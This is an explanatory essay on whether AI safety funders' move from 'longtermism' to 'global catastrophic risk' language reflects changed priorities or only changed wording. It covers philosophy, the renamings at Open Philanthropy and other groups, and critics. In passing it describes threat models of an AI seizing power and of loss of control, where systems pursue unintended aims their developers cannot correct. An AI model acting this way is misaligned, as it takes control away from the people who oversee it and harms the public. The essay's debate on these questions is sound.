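# AI safety's turn from future generations to people alive today: changed priorities or changed language

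## Longtermism, catastrophic risk and the case from people alive today

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its technical research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure whether they do. The rest of the field, usually called AI governance, covers laws, standards, company policies and international agreements. Around 2020, a large share of the money for both came from philanthropists in or close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. Many of them gave for an unusual reason, which was that they thought AI might determine the fate of everyone who could live over the next million years or more. They considered those future people, who would vastly outnumber people alive today, the main thing at stake.

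From about 2022, the same funders and organisations spoke more often about catastrophes that could kill people alive now. The largest funder renamed its longtermist programmes in 2023. Critics say only the wording changed. Judging whether they are right requires a few distinctions from moral philosophy and some knowledge of what donors and recruits heard in 2020.

### What longtermists claim

The standard definition comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In *Future People Count* (2022), a Publishers Weekly interview about his book *What We Owe the Future*, he defined longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) adopt it almost word for word in *Essays on Longtermism*. Ord (2020) had defined it more loosely in *The Precipice*, as taking seriously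 that "our own generation is but one page in a much longer story". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds longtermism appealing but rejects it. He quotes Ord's line in *Against Longtermism* (2022) and points out that Ord is thinking in millions of years.

This is the weak form, and it is fairly undemanding because "a" key priority leaves room for others. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, an article for people choosing careers, explicitly denies that the interests of future generations exclude those of the present one. In a review of the book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) complains that the definition is too undemanding to mean much. MacAskill argues for longtermism from three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant replaces "future people" with "philosophers" and gets an equally good argument for making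 philosophers a key moral priority.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the much stronger claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They count everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now, as the far future. More precisely, they claim that in the weightiest decisions people face, such as how to spend philanthropic money or which career to enter, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

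Greaves and MacAskill's argument for this is largely arithmetic. Their benchmark for the most good that money can do soon is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their main estimate of the number of people still to come is 10²⁴, with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a very cautious one of 10¹⁴. They assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Every $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the cautious one. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such figures for AI safety, and that the argument fails for anyone who discounts future welfare even modestly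 just because it comes later.

The same figures can be used to count only the eight billion or so people alive today. If the catastrophe kills all of them, $100 of AI safety work saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets achieve. On these assumptions, the case for preferring AI safety to bednets depends entirely on future generations. But Greaves and MacAskill chose the 0.1% risk to be conservative, and they also cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5%. If only that number changes, $100 saves 0.4 lives among people alive today, sixteen times what bednets achieve. Both calculations rely on the 1%, which is a guess, so neither result deserves much trust. Still, they show that the disagreement is about the size of the risk, since someone who thinks it is tiny needs to count future generations to justify the spending, and someone who thinks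 it is several per cent may not.

### The person-affecting view

All the calculations with large numbers depend on the assumption that adding happy people to the world is good. Many philosophers doubt this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Plant quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan for this view, that morality is "in favour of making people happy but indifferent about making happy people". If humanity dies out next year, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 will never exist, so the loss falls on none of them.

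A person-affecting view still counts extinction as a loss for each person it kills, and those people lose nearly everything. It does not count the absence of everyone who would have lived later, which is where the trillions come from.

MacAskill argues that distance in time is like distance in space. People thousands of miles away matter, so people thousands of years from now matter too. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical. He adds that present policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a policy that "improves" the far future mostly replaces one set of people with another. If Bob exists instead of Angela, the policy hasn't made anyone's life go better. MacAskill avoids this difficulty by adopting the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in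 it. Plant thinks he presents that view as far less controversial than it is.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that, for someone with person-affecting views, the far-future benefits of preventing extinction may not exceed the best near-future benefits, but they treat AI safety differently. In some of the scenarios that worry them, a superintelligent system, or a dictator equipped with one, takes control and a huge population lives on under that rule. Work on AI safety would then affect how well that population lives, not whether it exists. They admit that even this argument fails on the narrowest person-affecting views, under which worlds containing different people can't be compared, and they find those views implausible for that reason.

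Ord's broader reply is that most things that threaten extinction also threaten an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Nearly everybody agrees on sparing future generations that, he writes, so the dispute makes "not much practical difference". *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, a set of notes from early 2020, disputes this from inside the movement. The notes argue that the stakes are far smaller if one counts only the lower quality of life after a collapse, and not the loss of an entire spacefaring future. Lives after a collapse might also be worth living, in which case some of these views give little reason to prevent the collapse. And a collapsed civilisation may well recover or die out within a few thousand years, so few generations would live in that state. The notes still favour work on existential risk, but they make a good case that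 a person-affecting donor in 2020 could have thought AI safety valuable but ranked it below more predictable causes.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. For example, an AI system could seize power and permanently shut humans out of decisions about their own future. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of very large harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of the early twentieth century was a global catastrophe from which humanity recovered. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, put its death toll at 3–6% of the world's population.

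Almost every existential catastrophe would also be a global catastrophe. Extinction kills everyone, and a permanent collapse would presumably begin with deaths on an enormous scale. The exceptions are catastrophes that need not kill anybody, such as permanent technological stagnation, which Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to establish the study of existential risk, counts as existential. A funder can therefore replace "existential" with "global catastrophic" in the name of a programme and keep every grant. The wider term also includes disasters that Ord deliberately sets aside, such as new dark ages, "terrible though they would be".

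Longtermists and their critics disagree about what longtermism implies for those recoverable disasters. Bostrom once described such a catastrophe as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, treats the phrase as typical of longtermism. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had objected that in the next line Bostrom suggests regarding both kinds of disaster as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answers that this concession has almost no effect on the rest of Bostrom's writing. Torres has a point about the strong form of longtermism, which implies that a disaster that leaves the far future intact matters far less than one that ends it, even though the two are equally bad for the people who would die in them.

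### The funders and the recruiter

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funds much of the field. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, researches and recommends grants, most of which Good Ventures pays. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus area, and that it spent under $30 million a year in that area.

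The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants to individuals and young projects. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, and it ended that November when his exchange, FTX, collapsed.

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, advises students and professionals on careers that do the most good. It matters here because it steered people into AI safety and had to give them reasons to work in it.

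### How people argued for AI safety in 2020

80,000 Hours emphasised future generations. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, an episode of its podcast, Wiblin (2017) said that "the welfare of future generations should be our number one moral concern". When Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, Wiblin said on the same podcast that it was now the first book he would give anyone who wanted to know what 80,000 Hours recommends. Ord dedicates the book to the hundred billion people who came before us, to the seven billion now alive, and "to the trillions to come, whose existence lies in the balance".

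Ord and MacAskill both began by working on global poverty. Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and he writes that he turned to the future slowly because it seemed so much more abstract than present suffering. An argument about people who do not exist yet persuaded them both. Greaves and MacAskill apply the same argument to an imaginary donor, Shivani, and an imaginary graduate, Adam, who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They conclude that, in expectation, Shivani does better to fund AI safety than to reduce poverty, and that Adam, for similar reasons, does better to go into AI safety.

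When Open Philanthropy announced a second chief executive in 2021, it divided its work between a longtermist side and one called Global Health and Wellbeing. The longtermist team tended to judge a grant by "how much this grant raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future", and the other team by gains in health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy also warned that some premises of the longtermist work might not become clear for decades. It dropped the label "near-termist" because it thought the word wrongly suggested indifference to future generations.

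Arguments based on the interests of people alive today were still available. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Ethics of existential risk* lists Ord's five moral foundations for reducing existential risk, and the first is the death and suffering of people alive when the catastrophe comes. The others concern the future, duties to the past, the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's possible significance in the universe. Ord's estimates could alarm a reader who cared about none of those four. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, which makes 10% overall. How much of that danger fell on people alive in 2020 depended on how early in the century it came.

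Open Philanthropy used the present-generation framing even earlier. In an early 2015 post on its priorities, it listed AI among the global catastrophic risks it might work on, and ranked those risks partly by the chance of "massive global disruption to civilization" in the next century. The post never mentions future generations. In discussing pandemics, it says that work on long-run risks may be easier to sustain if it also brings benefits soon, but may then lose sight of its long-run mission.

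The case from people alive today was already on the first page of the argument in 2020, though it carried less weight, so nobody had to invent it after 2022. The change since then is one of emphasis. It may be because motives changed, and the people who run these funds and organisations stopped valuing AI safety mainly for the sake of the far future. Their priorities may have changed, meaning what they give money, staff and effort to when they have to choose. Or they may have changed their language, and given donors, recruits and the public a different reason for the same work. Any of these could happen without the others, so each is a separate question.

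## The programmes and funds that dropped the word longtermism, and the reasons they gave

Most of the renaming happened in 2023. Open Philanthropy removed "longtermism" from the names of a grant portfolio and the team that draws people into the field. Giving What We Can, Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors) and the research group Rethink Priorities made similar changes by the end of the year. Open Philanthropy had already dropped the word when it renamed its AI programme, and then itself, in the autumn of 2025.

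| Organisation | Old name | New name | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | "Near-termist" work | Global Health and Wellbeing | 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | 2023 |
| Giving What We Can | Safeguarding the long-term future, or "creating a better future" | Reducing global catastrophic risks | By November 2023 |
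| Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | November 2023 |
| Rethink Priorities | General Longtermism | Existential security | By the end of 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | 15 October 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | 18 November 2025 |

The organisations gave reasons for most of these changes, often in no more than a sentence or two. Some reasons concerned facts, for instance that AI could kill many people soon. More concerned audiences, such as that donors would find the new name easier to understand. Hardly any concerned values, and none of these organisations said it made the change because it now cared less about future generations.

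### Open Philanthropy's two portfolios

In 2021, Open Philanthropy replaced "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing" but kept "longtermist". It worried about how "near-termist" sounded, and it reasoned that the new name described the results this work was trying to achieve. "Longtermist" doesn't meet that standard, because it refers to a view in ethics rather than a result such as better health. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder who ran the longtermist side, described his causes as "directly aimed at affecting the very long-run future".

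Two years later, Open Philanthropy changed the name of its Longtermism portfolio, which included its work on AI and pandemics, to Global Catastrophic Risks. In a footnote to its next annual review, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, chief executive Alexander Berger (2024) wrote that the new name better reflected the view that AI and biological risks "aren't only 'long-term' issues", because both could threaten many lives in the near future.

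Taken literally, Berger's footnote is a factual claim about when the danger may come, and he doesn't say whose lives matter most. The word "only" also means he isn't rejecting the long-term case. Someone who supports AI safety for the sake of people a million years from now could agree with all of it, and so could someone with a person-affecting view. The footnote is therefore no evidence of whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had changed their values.

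The change may have come in 2023 partly because Berger's own expectations had shifted. Elsewhere in the review, he writes that rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI. Some of his colleagues were less surprised because they had already thought such breakthroughs likely. Presumably, they were already aware of the near-term danger before the name changed.

Berger was also concerned about reputation. He regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, because critics had turned the building into a symbol of effective altruist hypocrisy. He noted that journalists had grown sceptical of Open Philanthropy's influence over AI policy. He planned to hire a new head of communications to make the organisation's goals and motivations easier to understand, and he wanted "a little more independence" from the community and brand of effective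 altruism. Berger doesn't connect these concerns with the portfolio's new name, but their presence in the same document supports the suspicion that appearances played a part.

Berger announced a plan to roughly double the portfolio's spending over the next few years, provided there were good enough projects to fund. He argued mainly that the collapse of the FTX Future Fund had left good projects without money and that governments had begun to take AI risk seriously. Neither argument depends on whether the people at risk are alive today or not yet born.

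Open Philanthropy dropped both "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from the name of the team that recruits people into the field. It mentions the old name on the team's page but does not explain the change. The team's stated aim is to get more people working to prevent catastrophes that could endanger billions. People can share that aim without a theory about future generations, although Open Philanthropy also says it hopes to protect "the future of human civilization".

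The closest thing to an explanation is a post by Claire Zabel, who led the team. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) argued that people who recruit for work on existential risk should talk more about the risk itself and less about effective altruism or longtermism. She called this her own hypothesis and "not an official Open Phil position". Within six months of her post, the team had a new name that used neither term, so her reasoning probably had some influence. But the new name refers to global catastrophic risk, a wider category than the existential risk she wanted recruiters to emphasize.

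### Giving What We Can, Longview and Rethink Priorities

Giving What We Can, which groups the charities it recommends into a few broad causes, replaced its page *Safeguarding the long-term future* with one titled *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. The earlier page opens with an appeal to donors who want to protect future generations "rather than strictly helping individuals living in the present". The new page opens with an appeal to people worried about very large problems that could affect both people alive today and humanity's whole trajectory. Giving What We Can says there that it changed the title to better reflect "the causes and organisations we now recommend".

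Giving What We Can's recommendations had changed. The earlier page covers climate change, pandemics, AI and nuclear weapons. The later one keeps the last three and moves climate change to a separate answer, where Giving What We Can explains that its ongoing review of charity evaluators has not yet produced climate recommendations. In the sentence listing the main threats, "uncontrollable AI" has replaced "runaway climate change".

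None of this makes the list more focused on the interests of people alive today. On the earlier page, Giving What We Can had singled out climate change as a cause with strong evidence of serious damage and practical ways to make progress. A donor who wanted to help living people and distrusted speculation might well have chosen it over the other three causes.

Much of the old argument also survived under the new title. Both versions begin by appealing to concern for "our children, our children's children", and both say that the threats affect everyone who could ever live. Giving What We Can still tells donors who read to the end of the page that these risks are largest when one counts future generations, and that anyone who gives future people less weight than people alive today might be less interested in the whole area.

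Giving What We Can and Longview launched the Longtermism Fund in August 2022, when they expected longtermism to become much more mainstream. Longview chose the grants and Giving What We Can wrote the publicity. A year later, Giving What We Can set out to evaluate the fund and decide whether to recommend it. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, explains that Giving What We Can handed the communications to Longview to reduce the conflict of interest in judging a fund it had helped launch and promote. The fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund at the same time, and Townsend told donors that there was no "material change to the fund's grantmaking".

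The conflict of interest explains why Giving What We Can stopped writing the fund's reports. It doesn't explain the new name, because Longview could have run the fund alone and still called it the Longtermism Fund. Townsend gives no separate reason for the name in the evaluation.

After that, the fund's description changed more gradually than its name had. In April 2024 Giving What We Can still told donors that the fund supported organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity". By November 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) described the focus as global catastrophic risks from emerging technology such as AI. A later page, Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, called these "global security risks". In 2026 Longview decided to close the fund and concentrate on advising major donors. The closing notice, Longview Philanthropy's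 *Emerging Challenges Fund*, says Longview launched the fund so that any donor could support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies", and does not mention the original name.

The subjects the fund supported barely changed in that time. In 2024 it funded work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to its closing notice, it gave more than $3.5 million over its lifetime to organisations working on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. This is a clear case of a change in language rather than priorities, at least at the level of broad topics, and Townsend had said as much at the start.

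Rethink Priorities renamed its longtermism work without giving a reason. Its review of 2023 reports that 10% of its resources that year went to "existential security", described in a footnote as "formerly called General Longtermism". The organisation spent about $11.4 million in 2023, so this work cost a little over $1 million. AI was a separate and larger item, at 23%.

Unlike the others, Rethink Priorities replaced "longtermist" with "existential" in its team's name. "Existential" refers to the narrow class of risks that longtermists care most about, so the new name no longer mentioned the philosophy but still reflected its main practical conclusion. Staff still referred to "our longtermist work" when replying to a donor who asked about restricting a gift to one area. The new name didn't last long, as the people from that team and the AI governance department later moved to work under "a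 new banner".

### Whether public relations drove the change

Giving What We Can launched its new recommendations on 27 November 2023, announcing them in *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (2023). The same day, Tom Barnes published a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift", in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023). As examples of the shift, he listed the new name of Zabel's team, her post, the renamed Longtermism Fund and a new Giving What We Can fund called Risks and Resilience. He had also noticed the shift in conversation. He guessed that concern about public relations explained almost all of it, but said he was pretty uncertain.

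Barnes thought the new language would probably attract more donors and workers, which a longtermist ought to welcome, but he worried that some longtermist work would lose out. He also objected on grounds of honesty, arguing that an organisation shouldn't persuade people to do something for one reason when it wants them to do it for another, unless it is open about that. He found it disorienting that the community had gone from excitement over MacAskill's book to nearly disowning the word longtermism, with very little admission that anything had happened.

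He had a point about the lack of admission. Open Philanthropy gave its reason for renaming its portfolio in a footnote, four months after he wrote. Rethink Priorities also used a footnote but gave no reason. The evaluation of the Longtermism Fund explained a change of management but not the new name.

Michael Townsend, the researcher who wrote that evaluation, answered Barnes the next day. He said that Giving What We Can's reason for changing the name of its cause area "really was not based on PR". It wanted a category that donors with different values could all support. Some would give to safeguard future generations, and others because they thought catastrophes in the next few decades were likely and preventable enough to make preventing them the best way to help people alive today. Townsend added that he finds longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from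 it. His denial is more believable because he regretted the general direction of the change he was defending.

Townsend's explanation is still largely about audiences. Giving What We Can had not changed its view of future people, but it wanted more kinds of donors to see their own reasons for supporting the cause. Townsend also said that the organisation would happily include recommendations that make sense only from a longtermist perspective. So a donor who chose this category to protect people alive today could end up funding work that they would reject on those grounds, which is close to what Barnes feared. The charge of deception is weaker, because Giving What We Can says on the same page that the case is strongest for people who care about future generations.

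Zabel replied a day after Townsend, writing that for her "this isn't mostly a PR thing". She said she had drafted and shared her post in the summer of 2022, long before publishing it. She wrote that people doing outreach were often trying to interest others in AI risk or global catastrophic risks (GCR) but kept using older terms that described those subjects less well. She added that shorter AI timelines (earlier estimates of when AI will transform society) had since strengthened her preference for "GCR" over "longtermism".

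Zabel wrote the memo in July 2022, a month before MacAskill's book came out and four months before FTX collapsed, so she can't have been reacting to the trouble that followed either event. In the published version she lists public relations among the arguments against her proposal, because effective altruism's more likeable causes, such as helping the global poor, had made existential risk seem less weird. She thought this advantage had shrunk or vanished, though. Her worry about honesty was the opposite of Barnes's. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk.

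The memo shows what Zabel thought about her own proposal, a view she qualified with "mostly" and "for me". It can't show why Open Philanthropy renamed her team in 2023 rather than 2022, or what motivated the people who renamed the whole portfolio.

Some of this disagreement comes from the term "PR", which covers at least two motives. An organisation may want to escape an embarrassing association, which Barnes seems to suspect and Townsend and Zabel deny. It may also want to use words that will reach more people, which Townsend and Zabel more or less say they wanted. The second motive is compatible with complete honesty, provided that the reasons the organisation offers are true and it doesn't hide its own reasons.

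A commenter named Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety and isn't a longtermist, objected to the term for a different reason. She thought it implied that everyone doing the actual work was a longtermist and that talk of catastrophe was for outsiders' benefit. In her view, the new language helped build a coalition that already included people like her. Barnes replied that the key question was whether impartial donors who give longtermism almost no credence would do more good by supporting AI safety than by supporting animal welfare or global health. He saw nothing wrong with recruiting such donors if this was true, and Vanessa thought it was.

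Two other replies disputed Barnes's assumptions. David Moss, who had tested messages for several organisations, knew of no research that directly compared how the public responds to longtermism and to catastrophic risk, and he warned that such tests often produce surprising results. If public relations was the motive, the organisations were probably acting on a hunch. A commenter called Arepo doubted that much of a shift was happening. He noted that the Long-Term Future Fund was still operating under its old name, while a fund for global health and development had closed.

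The reasons given in the exchange, however sincere, could not settle the question of motive. An organisation can believe for years that AI may kill many people soon and change its labels only when the old word becomes awkward. Its stated reason is then true, and its staff believe it, but the awkwardness prompted the change. The reason for a new name also does not show whether the grants changed. When these organisations commented on their grants, as Townsend did, they tended to say that little had changed.

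### Open Philanthropy's new names in 2025

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI". The programme's name had never included the word longtermism, but the change is relevant because Open Philanthropy said in some detail what was staying the same. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says that some people had wrongly concluded from the old name that the organisation opposed AI, or technological progress in general. This reason is plainly about public perception, and Open Philanthropy had given none like it when it renamed its portfolio in 2023. A footnote gives two smaller reasons, that the new name is shorter and that it is better to say what one is for than what one is against.

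Open Philanthropy also had a substantive reason for the change. It thought some of the best opportunities in AI might lie in securing very large benefits, which the old name did not cover. But it said that its core priorities were unchanged, that it was not leaving any area of grantmaking, and that "the vast majority" of the work it funded was still aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. It expected most of the best opportunities to remain in reducing that risk, because markets neglect such work, competition between developers discourages it, and governments have been slow to respond.

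In a companion post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI causing human extinction, Open Philanthropy reassured readers that its views on the likelihood of loss of control had not changed. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and can no longer correct. Open Philanthropy still found it "scarily plausible" that this would lead to human extinction. But it distinguished itself from people who believe that this danger "overwhelmingly dominates" all other risks and all possible benefits, and said that its priorities overlapped with theirs but were not the same.

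The two posts are consistent, and the second quotes much of the first, but Open Philanthropy emphasised that it liked technology when writing for the general public and that it still feared extinction when writing for LessWrong. Reading only one post could give a lopsided idea of the programme, which is a good reason not to infer an organisation's beliefs from how it presents its work to one audience.

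The posts also make it harder to describe the change as a turn towards people alive today. Open Philanthropy's examples of benefits include faster scientific discovery and better health, which people alive now could enjoy. But on LessWrong it also expressed interest in work on "better futures", which concerns how good the future will be as well as whether humanity survives to see it. Barnes had feared that a focus on catastrophes would crowd out this concern, among other things.

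A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation explained that it changed its name mainly because it had begun to work with many donors, while outsiders still saw it as an arm of Good Ventures. People also confused it with other organisations, and "open" no longer fitted because it had long since ended its practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. It had considered keeping the name and redesigning only the website, until a naming agency suggested one its leaders liked.

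Coefficient Giving's reasons all concern its donors, its public image and how it works, not when a catastrophe might come or whom it might harm. The organisation said that its mission was unchanged. With the new name, its programmes became funds that other donors can join, each with its own page. These donors may not share the philosophy of the people who set up the programmes, so Coefficient Giving has more reason than before to describe each fund in terms that most of them would accept. It has not disowned the older rationale. It still divides its money among several sets of assumptions about how to do good, and it lists "reducing risks that could affect future generations" as one of these approaches.

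## The charge that the goals stayed and only the language changed

In 2023, Townsend tried to reassure donors that the Longtermism Fund's new name meant no material change to its grants. A critic of longtermism could read this as an admission that only the language had changed. If the same people are funding the same work, the talk of people alive today may just be a more attractive label for an old project.

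Critics make three different complaints. The most serious is that leaders of the field still care mainly about the far future and hide it because outsiders would find it strange. The second is only that the priorities have stayed the same under a new name, whether or not those leaders are sincere. The third is that "near-term" still refers to catastrophes that haven't happened, and leaves out harms that AI already does through biased algorithms, data theft and surveillance.

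Émile Torres and Mollie Gleiberman, two of the critics who allege concealment most directly, made their fullest arguments before most of the renamings. They were criticising how longtermists promoted their view, and their arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover organisations that later stopped mentioning it.

### Torres on the marketing of longtermism

Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the main version of the concealment charge in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), published in Salon a few weeks after MacAskill's book came out. The article's best evidence is a post MacAskill wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. MacAskill was deciding whether "longtermism" should mean being particularly concerned that the long run goes well, or being more concerned about the long run than about anything else. He thought the second view was "probably right" but chose the first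 definition, because much of the public already found it attractive and because "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if people accepted it and acted on it. Torres concludes that MacAskill chose it essentially for marketing reasons.

That reading seems fair, and the later renamings fit the same pattern. The weak form of longtermism is less demanding than the strong one, and people can worry about "global catastrophic risk" without thinking about the far future at all. Each change let more people support the work without accepting the philosophy.

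The post is much weaker as evidence that MacAskill was hiding something. He explained his reasoning on a public website, and two years later he and Greaves published a long defence of the strong view. Anyone who believes the strong view also believes the weak one, so he wasn't asking the public to accept anything he thought false.

Torres also points out that MacAskill's book leaves out vast populations of "digital people", conscious beings living in computer simulations, although Greaves and MacAskill had written that the Milky Way might hold 10⁴⁵ of them. Asked about this on Reddit, MacAskill replied that he had wanted to discuss digital minds but ran out of space. Torres guesses that he feared the idea would put readers off. Torres may be right, and people who read only the book do get a tamer idea of where longtermism can lead. But MacAskill discussed the subject when someone asked, and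 linked to a paper about it.

Some of Torres's other guesses are weaker. Torres suggests that Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six because the number is memorable, and alarming enough to attract money without making the situation seem hopeless. Torres offers no evidence about how Ord chose the figure. Torres also quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who says that some people in effective altruism and existential risk seem "willing to say whatever will achieve their goals", but the quotation includes no example.

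Torres has kept making the charge as the language has changed. In October 2025, the online magazine Truthdig introduced an article by Torres by claiming that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had just published a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Transhumanists want to use technology to profoundly change humans, for example by ending ageing or moving minds into computers.

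By May 2026, Torres's emphasis had changed. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), they describe people who fear AI and people who want to build it faster as followers of the same futuristic faith. Torres is claiming here that old beliefs persist, which can be true even if everyone involved is open about them.

### Transhumanism and the TESCREAL bundle

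Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes the charge of repackaging more bluntly than the other critics. She spent four years reading what effective altruists publish online and collected more than 12,000 documents, of which she analysed 4,836. In the first of two papers, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she argues that the movement has always produced two kinds of material, one mostly about global poverty for the public and new recruits, and another about AI and extinction for committed members. She quotes MacAskill writing approvingly in 2012 that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation".

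In her second paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), Gleiberman goes back further, to the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s. She describes them as mostly libertarians who wanted new technology as fast as possible. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the others that they would win more support by stressing safety and fairness. The following year, Bostrom made a philosophical argument for caution. He calculated that colonising nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives, but that far more would be lost if a catastrophe prevented colonisation altogether. He concluded that, for standard utilitarians, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be reducing existential risk.

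Gleiberman considers longtermism a "skillful rebranding" of these ideas. She writes that the "outer justification has changed" while the core agenda "remains strikingly the same", and she calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism. On her account, protecting people alive today would be at least the fourth justification for the same project, after technological optimism, humanitarian concern about safety, and longtermism. This is probably the strongest form of the charge, because when a movement has changed its reasons several times but kept its agenda, there is some reason to be suspicious of the next change.

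Gleiberman shows convincingly that the ideas share a history, but that history is weak evidence of what a grantmaker believed in 2023. Bostrom's conclusion was also conditional on accepting utilitarianism. Part of the agenda Gleiberman describes is building superintelligent AI, and she thinks talk of safety serves to protect that effort. But Yudkowsky, a central figure in her history, now wants to stop AI research indefinitely. He may still hope for a transhumanist future one day, but he is hardly using safety as cover for reaching it quickly.

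He has not hidden that hope either. His institute, then called the Singularity Institute, told donors in 2002 that creating superhuman intelligence was the most effective way to help the largest number of people, according to appeals that Gleiberman quotes. Readers who first encounter him through his 2025 book may not know about these appeals, but he published them to raise money.

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru place these beliefs in a wider family they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping visions of a future in which technology transforms humanity and spreads it through space, and rationalism is the community Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres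 argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's, is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. They say that people in this movement harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres aim this charge about language mainly at the race to build AGI, and a foundation that renames a grant programme is at most a secondary target. Globaia notes in a simplified guide to their paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views in the bundle. Torres makes the link to AI safety more directly in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, writing that people in this milieu saw AGI as the simplest route to a utopia of trillions among the stars, until some began to worry that it would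 destroy humanity "and along with it, this utopian future". On this reading, people who warn of extinction are mostly concerned about losing that utopia.

Some of them may be, but someone who thinks AI will kill everyone on Earth has other reasons to object, including their own survival. The best-known reply to the concept is Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the term can help outsiders, since Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built quickly, agree on almost no policy but both assume that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted them all. Effective altruists often worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Safety researchers don't have to be longtermists either; Vanessa,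 for example, told Barnes that she wasn't one.

### Whether any of this amounts to concealment

The most obvious evidence for continuity, that the money and the people are largely the same, is poor evidence about motives. If Zabel or Berger had sincerely come to care most about people alive today, they would still have kept their jobs and probably many of their grants.

Quotations are better evidence of what people think, provided critics use them fairly. Balwit complained that Torres left out Bostrom's qualification, and a passage in *Selling "longtermism"* is open to a similar complaint. Torres concludes there that the movement's ultimate aim is "maximizing the fraction of the world's wealth controlled by longtermists". Those words come from a forum post in which one person considers whether to spend money now or invest it, and calls it plausible that winning people over matters about as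 much as controlling wealth. The comparison may be unappealing, but one person's tentative remark doesn't establish a whole movement's aim.
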